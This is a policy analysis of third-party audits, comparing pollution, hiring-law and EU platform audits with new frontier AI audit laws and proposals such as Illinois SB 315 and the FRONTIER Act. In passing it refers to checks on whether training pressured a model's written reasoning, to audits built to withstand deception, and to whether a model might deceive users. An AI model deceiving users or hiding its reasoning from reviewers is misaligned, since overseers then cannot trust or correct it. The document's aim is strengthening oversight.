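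EY also declined to give an opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms, saying that algorithms can behave in unintended ways and contain biases. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in audits of other platforms. Holznagel points out that these risks are a reason to examine algorithms more closely. The same exclusion in an audit of a frontier AI model would leave almost nothing to examine.

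### Platforms that define their own benchmarks

Many duties in the Act use words that are open to interpretation. For example, a platform must suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, which leads to a 24-hour block in the country concerned. Holznagel considers this generous to offenders. Facebook also defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours.

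EY's report copied the wording of the law as the standard for the audit and added Facebook's definitions where they existed. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, stated that EY would not provide legal interpretations. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. Such an audit can establish that Facebook follows its own rules, but the Act requires auditors to assess whether it complies with the law.

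According to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*, the final EU rules on audits removed any suggestion that auditors could replace the management's criteria with their own, a change many auditors and platforms had asked for. An auditor who thinks a benchmark is too weak can still say so, but the rules, reproduced by EURLexa, allow it to do this within a conclusion of "positive with comments".

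One argument for letting companies propose benchmarks is that they know what their systems can do. Another is that if every auditor interpreted the law for itself, two platforms with the same practices might get different results. Holznagel accepts that audits would become more subjective but sees this as an advantage, because competing interpretations help to work out what a vague law requires. The audits have at least made the benchmarks public, so regulators can now object to them. Before the audits, outsiders did not know that Facebook tolerated six violations a year under this rule.

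Auditors treated the duty to assess systemic risks in much the same way. They mostly checked whether the platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure, but not whether it had identified the right risks. METR went much further in its reviews for Anthropic.

### What the platforms changed

X provides the clearest record of a company's response, and it is not encouraging. FTI issued conclusions even on duties that were under investigation. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, moderation and advertising contributed to systemic risks. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. It treated this policy purely as a protection, and FTI thought it should also have considered the policy's risks.

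X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the law was still unclear and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the second audit it hired BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Of the 19 platforms audited twice, only X and AliExpress changed auditor. Albert has no proof that X switched to get a gentler report, and the Act allows a change of auditor, but the switch left the critical findings without follow-up.

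Pornhub, by contrast, has received critical reports from FTI two years running. FTI rated it non-compliant on protecting minors both times, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). So an auditor can be tough on the company that pays it. But Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and drive users to less safe sites.

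There are some signs that platforms are fixing breaches. The audit report that Google (2025) published for its Play app store has a separate category for breaches that the company fixed during the year or under its response to the previous audit. The category is useful, but it combines repairs that an auditor prompted with others that Google may have made anyway. Many recommendations were modest. For example, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search asked for clearer policies on when to carry out an extra risk assessment before launching a new feature, which a platform can provide in full by rewriting a document.

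The Commission seems to have had more influence on child safety than the auditors did. It published guidelines in July 2025, and in the next round most companies compared their practices with them. Meta said it had fully integrated the guidelines, and Snapchat added risks such as access by children under 13 and the recruitment of children into crime. Auditors may have helped by checking against the guidelines, but only after the Commission had set a clear standard.

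These audits will soon apply to an AI company. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 because it can search the web, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). These duties include assessing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being. If current practice continues, OpenAI will choose the auditor and supply many of the definitions used to judge whether the company has done enough.

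### Design features that the evidence supports

Compulsion alone achieved little in any of the three cases. The factories under the old rules in Gujarat were also subject to compulsory audits, with severe penalties on paper, and their auditors still invented readings. The differences in design matter more:

| | Gujarat, new rules | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | Employer | Platform |
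| Who pays | Central fund | Employer | Platform |
| Who sets the standard | Regulator | Nobody sets a minimum ratio | The law, often as the platform defines it |
| Who decides whether the duty applies | Regulator | In practice, the employer | European Commission |

The evidence is strongest for having someone other than the company choose and pay the auditor, and for checking the auditor's work, because the Gujarat study of this combination is the only experiment. X's change of auditor is consistent with its findings. It also suggests that a company's power to replace a critical auditor may do more harm than paying the auditor's fee, since FTI criticised two companies that paid it. A law could let the company keep paying but fix the auditor's term and require the regulator's consent to a change. Limiting how long an auditor may serve is not enough, because Gujarat already had such a limit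 when auditors were inventing readings.

Auditors should face random, unannounced checks. The Comptroller's review in New York shows that the agency enforcing an audit law also needs oversight.

A regulator should also decide which companies the duty covers, preferably by a figure that outsiders can verify, such as the EU's threshold of 45 million users. Even in Gujarat, about 30% of the factories submitted no audit in a given year, usually claiming to be exempt. Where a law has to depend on facts that only the company knows, it could require any company that considers itself exempt to file a signed explanation. New York's inspectors could then have checked those explanations.

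The evidence for outside benchmarks is weaker, since nobody has compared platforms audited against their own definitions with platforms audited against someone else's. But the Gujarat auditors' lies were detectable only because the regulator had set a numerical limit that the colleges could measure against. An auditor who accepted OpenAI's undisclosed thresholds for biological risk without seeing them would be in a worse position than EY was at Facebook. Laws requiring audits of frontier developers could at least make companies disclose such thresholds to the auditor and the regulator before testing begins.

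Penalties need to rise with the seriousness of the failure, and companies need to expect them, as the owners of Gujarat's dirtiest factories did. In New York, by contrast, an employer risked more by publishing an unfavourable audit than by publishing nothing.

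## Laws that require audits of frontier AI developers

Illinois is the first American state to make frontier AI developers hire an outside auditor every year. The duty begins in 2028, so there are no results yet. California and New York have passed related laws that don't require audits, the European Union relies mainly on outside testing of models, and a bill in Congress would go further than any of them. The Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Only the bill in Congress would have a licensed outsider judge the quality of the framework itself.

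### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52–5 in the state Senate and 110–0 in the House. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind, after those of California and New York, and the only one of the three that requires an annual independent audit.

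According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act's whistleblower protections and its duty to file a disclosure statement with the state start on 1 January 2027. Large developers do not need a safety framework or an audit until 1 January 2028.

The framework must cover how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, governs itself, protects its models and uses outside evaluators. It must also address the risks of models the company uses only internally. The Act gives auditors rights of access and sets rules for reporting, keeping and publishing their results. Members of the public cannot sue under it, and it exempts some information from the state's freedom of information law. The state can seek civil penalties, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes a separate penalty for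 repeat violations.

The developer hires its own auditor. Factories in Gujarat did the same under the rules that produced so many false pollution reports.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither requires annual third-party audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out. New York amended the RAISE Act after its governor signed it, bringing it closer to California's law, but the final version still relies on companies to report on themselves. Violations of the act carry penalties of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations, but the state has to learn of them without a required audit.

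California then added a voluntary scheme. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the same day in 2026. SB 813 sets up "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess AI systems and models, under the direction of the state's Government Operations Agency. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it the first such AI safety law in the nation. That claim is fair with respect to the verification bodies, but companies can decline to be assessed.

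AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. A committee analysis for the California Legislature, written before the bill passed, says auditors could disclose a client's information only in a few listed circumstances, such as to obey a subpoena, answer an official inquiry from a regulator or consult another registered auditor. Confidentiality rules like these would make it easier for a company to give auditors access. The exception for regulators is important because an auditor who finds something alarming would otherwise have few people to tell.

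### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Providers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or by other means.

Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A company may skip the outside tests if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be acceptable, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. There are few such evaluators, so the second exception could matter a good deal.

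The Code also requires signatories to assess, at least once a year, whether their framework is adequate and whether they are adhering to it. Outsiders test the model, but the company makes this assessment itself and sends it to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and fine a provider that breaks the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

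| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Large frontier developers | Companies that volunteer | Large frontier developers | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk |
| What outsiders check | Compliance, every year | AI systems and models, including against state law | Nothing compulsory | The models' systemic risks |
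| Who may do it | An independent third party hired by the developer | Verification bodies and registered auditors that meet state standards | No rule needed | Qualified independent evaluators |
| What becomes public | The framework and audit results, with some information protected | The state's registry of auditors | The developer's framework | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to manage the risks |
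| Penalty | Civil penalties, with a separate one for repeat violations | None for declining an assessment | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### A weak framework that a company fully obeys

The law firm Akerman writes that Illinois auditors must determine whether developers are "actually adhering to their stated protocols". This can mean little. Suppose Company A, a developer, has a framework with four promises, and an honest and competent auditor has access to everything.

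| Company A's promise | What the auditor finds | What nobody has checked |
|---|---|---|
| Give every new model a 200-question biology exam | Staff gave the exam to all three new models | Whether the exam measures the ability to help make a weapon |
| Class a model as dangerous if it scores above 95% | The best score was 93%, correctly calculated | Whether a model with a lower score could already help a novice |
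| Have a committee "consider" more safeguards for a dangerous model | No model reached the threshold, so the committee never had to meet | Whether the committee would do anything |
| Protect model weights under the company's security policy | Staff followed the policy | Whether the policy would stop a skilled thief |

The auditor correctly reports full compliance. Suppose a model that scores 85% can guide a novice through making a pathogen. If all three models scored above 85%, Company A has released three dangerous models without breaking a promise. More access would only make the auditor more certain that staff had marked the exam correctly.

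Company B has a much better framework. The company removes a model's refusals before testing, hires biologists to watch novices use the model in a laboratory, and promises not to release anything above a low threshold. It makes forty specific promises and misses two deadlines, so its audit lists two violations. Company A's audit lists none, so someone who compares the audits will wrongly trust Company A more.

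Worse, Company B can improve its next audit by writing a framework more like Company A's. Zhu compared successive versions of companies' frameworks and found that companies were already weakening them when they faced no legal penalty for breaking them. An audit law gives their lawyers another reason to write that the company will "consider" a measure instead of committing to it. Illinois requires every framework to cover a list of subjects, so a company can't leave out biology or security altogether, but Company A's framework already mentions both.

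A compliance audit is still valuable because only someone with inside access can tell whether staff ran the tests. Once an auditor has confirmed that a company follows its written policies, debate can move on to whether those policies are enough. Akerman loosely compares Illinois's approach to American securities law, under which companies disclose information and the public judges it. The comparison is less reassuring for catastrophic risks, because someone harmed by a pathogen never had a choice, unlike an investor who can sell the shares after seeing a company's disclosures.

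### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of review

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require both an audit of compliance and an assessment of adequacy. Each would apply to a different group of companies. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), sets out the July version:

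| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | The same, but with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending |
| What the outsider checks | Whether the company follows its framework | Whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level |
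| Who does it | A competent third party, every year | A verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department, continuously |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

The company would publish a redacted version of the compliance audit. The bill would also have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks, including those of companies below the higher threshold.

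Company A would probably fail the adequacy assessment, because a verification organisation could reject the biology exam itself. But the bill's standard is difficult to apply. It counts risk reduction as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $300 billion in benefits, and a verifier estimates a 1% chance that it will cause a $20 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $200 billion, so the model passes. If another verifier puts the chance at 2%, the expected loss is $400 billion and the model fails. Nobody can measure the difference between 1% and 2%, and the benefits are just as uncertain. Many people would also object to a 1% chance of such a disaster whatever the benefits, particularly if the benefits go to others.

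The bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. The rule is clever, but it depends on somebody discovering the failure, and a model can pose a serious risk for years without causing a disaster.

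A verifier's findings could lead the government to suspend a model's development or use, and METR's reviews have never had comparable enforcement. A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could order the suspension. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the company could challenge it.

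The bill bars a compliance auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, but lets the developer pay for the audit. It is unclear whether this would exclude Accenture, which has a commercial interest in Anthropic because it sells services based on Anthropic's models. Licensed verifiers would face stricter rules, since they would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and report their sources of funding.

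Supporters like that the bill leaves the technical standards to the verifiers. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls it the most promising proposal so far for this reason. Fathom, a group that promotes the verification model, argues that competing verifiers would keep improving their methods. Competition can also weaken their reviews, since a developer choosing among licensed verifiers may prefer the most agreeable one. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on LessWrong, raises a practical concern about the office that would issue the licences, which would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. A weak office would have trouble telling good verifier plans from bad ones.

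OpenAI has supported the bill's requirement that an outside body judge whether a developer's safety measures are rigorous enough, but it has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

### The bill's status in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act was still in committee at the start of December. It was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might be ready for a floor vote in December. No hearing on the bill appears to have followed.

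After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, the danger METR was studying at Anthropic that autumn. Trahan published a summary on 19 November but had not released the full text by the end of the month.

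Her most important change for audits concerns state law. The July version would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, including third-party auditing, and Trahan's office named the Illinois Act among its targets. The November version would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Illinois could therefore lose its audit requirement before the first audit under the July version, but would probably keep it under the November version.

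The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and a bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced. Three speakers at a Washington event on 1 December, including a state legislator and the head of a technology trade group, doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### Designs for a compliance review

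Legislators who require a compliance audit still have to decide what it involves. Homewood and colleagues work through the choices in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). They wrote for companies that hire reviewers voluntarily, but a law has to settle the same six matters:

- who conducts the review
- what information the reviewer may use
- how the reviewer judges compliance
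- what the company discloses afterwards
- how the findings affect decisions to develop or release a model
- when reviews take place

They describe a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach to each of the six, so a company can begin modestly and do more later. It can also be more ambitious on some than on others. For example, it might give a reviewer wide access but disclose only that a review took place.

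Judging compliance with a simple yes or no for each promise makes results easy to compare but treats a late report like an untested model. A graded judgement can separate the two, but it gives more discretion to a reviewer whom the company pays. The promises are also often vague. If a framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently" reduce a risk, the reviewer has to decide what counts as sufficient, so the compliance review becomes partly a review of adequacy, whether or not lawmakers intended it. The accounting firms that audited Facebook and other platforms mostly avoided such judgements by adopting the company's definitions. A law could prevent this by requiring auditors to state how they interpreted each vague promise and whether they thought the company's interpretation was reasonable.

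If a company skips a test in March, an annual audit may not find this until December, after millions of people have used the model. A review before each major release would be more useful but harder to fit into the company's schedule.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a company's practices against its own policies, the relevant laws and industry best practice. Company A would pass when judged against its own policies but do badly against best practice. They also want auditors to be free to choose the tests and criteria, instead of only confirming that the company's preferred ones give the stated result.

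Because audits differ so much in depth, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What a reader can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, in a time-limited audit | A particular system seems to have certain properties, provided the company was honest | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
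| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | The company as a whole seems to manage its risks as described, though it could still have deceived the auditor | Near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Broader evidence about systems, staff and processes, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | The conclusion would survive more kinds of error and concealment | Not yet feasible |
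| AAL-4 | Continuous verification designed to withstand deception | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on a model's written reasoning. To investigate the same question, an auditor at the lowest level might ask the company and examine its answer. At AAL-2, the auditor would read training records and interview staff. At AAL-3, it might check those records against other systems that staff could not easily alter. At AAL-4, it would also need to show that the records were complete and that no secret training run had taken place, which nobody currently knows how to do at a large company.

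The levels are helpful, but they describe how well the auditor knows the facts, so a high level does not imply a good result. An AAL-4 audit of Company A, limited to compliance, would establish beyond reasonable doubt that the company had followed its framework, even though the framework is useless. Illinois's requirement for an "independent audit" could mean almost any level on this scale unless state officials or the profession settle on one.

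METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic looked more like AAL-2 than its earlier written reviews did, because METR could compare internal data with interviews. But Brundage and colleagues say an auditor should be able to see how a company divides its computing power, and Anthropic cancelled METR's check of this, which a legal right of access would have prevented.

The paper also proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion lapse when any of them stops being true. Slow-changing matters such as governance would get a thorough periodic review, a new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra one, and software would monitor for changes in between. This would suit AI much better than an annual report, because an Illinois audit published in January could be badly out of date by spring if the company had trained new models since.

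### What an ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 certificate proves

Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argued at the Washington event that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. Keith reported that he suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). AI developers already hold certificates and audit reports based on established standards, and their customers often ask for them.

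ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. To be certified, a company must set policies, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certification body then checks that these processes exist and staff use them. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had been certified.

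This is useful because most of the companies SaferAI graded scored zero on internal audit. But the standard doesn't define how much help with a biological weapon is too much, or specify a test that would detect it. The company largely decides which risks matter and how much risk it will accept. Company A could probably obtain the certificate without changing its biology exam. The certificate also covers only activities in its stated scope, so a reader should check whether that includes training new models or only selling access to finished ones.

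SOC 2 comes from the American accounting profession. It always covers the security of a service, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. It leads to an accountant's report, not a certificate, though companies often talk as if the two were the same. For a Type 1 report, the accountant examines whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. For example, if the company's rule is that former employees lose access within a day, the accountant takes a sample of people who left and checks when their accounts were closed.

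A Type 2 report is therefore decent evidence that a company follows ordinary security practices. It is relevant to the theft of model weights only if the systems that store the weights are in scope, and even then it doesn't show that the controls would stop a foreign intelligence service. It provides no evidence about whether the model will deceive its users or help someone plan an attack.

A law could sensibly let auditors rely on both for routine matters and spend their time on other matters. But accepting either as proof that a frontier developer is safe would be a serious mistake.

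### Objections to compulsory audits

Homewood and colleagues accept that reviews cost money, create security risks and can damage a company's reputation, but argue that practices from other industries can reduce all three problems.

Cost seems the easiest objection to answer for companies of this size. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work, plus the time of Anthropic's own staff. Even a team twenty times larger would be a small expense for a company that meets the FRONTIER Act's lower threshold of $1 billion in development spending over three years. Delay could do more harm than the expense, since a company that waits a month for an auditor may lose customers to a competitor.

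Leaks are a more serious concern because an auditor with deep access could learn how to build a better model. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system analyse it and report only the result. These measures would help, but a financial auditor who changes jobs can't take much that a competitor could use, whereas a few sentences about a training method might be very valuable. Using AI to summarise evidence also introduces a new source of error, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack discovered.

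False assurance is harder to prevent, because a company can advertise that it passed an audit and few customers will read what the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its scope, its level of assurance and the reasoning behind its conclusions. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the board that supervises American accounting firms. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the nonprofit's standards. New York's hiring law and the Gujarat experiment both support the case for supervising auditors. These measures would not fix an audit that examines the wrong thing, so Illinois's auditors should at least have to state prominently that they did not judge whether the framework was adequate.

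There are also too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose several grades of accreditation, and partnerships in which, for example, a security firm and a group of AI researchers share the work. The FRONTIER Act would likewise allow licensed verifiers to subcontract specialised parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it. Illinois's audit requirement starts a year and a half after the law's signing, which gives auditors some time to hire and train. If they can't find enough capable people, firms experienced in other kinds of audit will probably take the work and mainly check documents, because that is what they know how to do.

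Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, is considering whether his state should require audits and how to avoid a conflict of interest when companies choose and pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't choose an auditor for being lenient, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and the AI industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. A waiting period would have dealt with the awkward job offer that a member of METR's team received from Anthropic during the assessment, but because the field is so small, it might also discourage some of the best people from becoming auditors.
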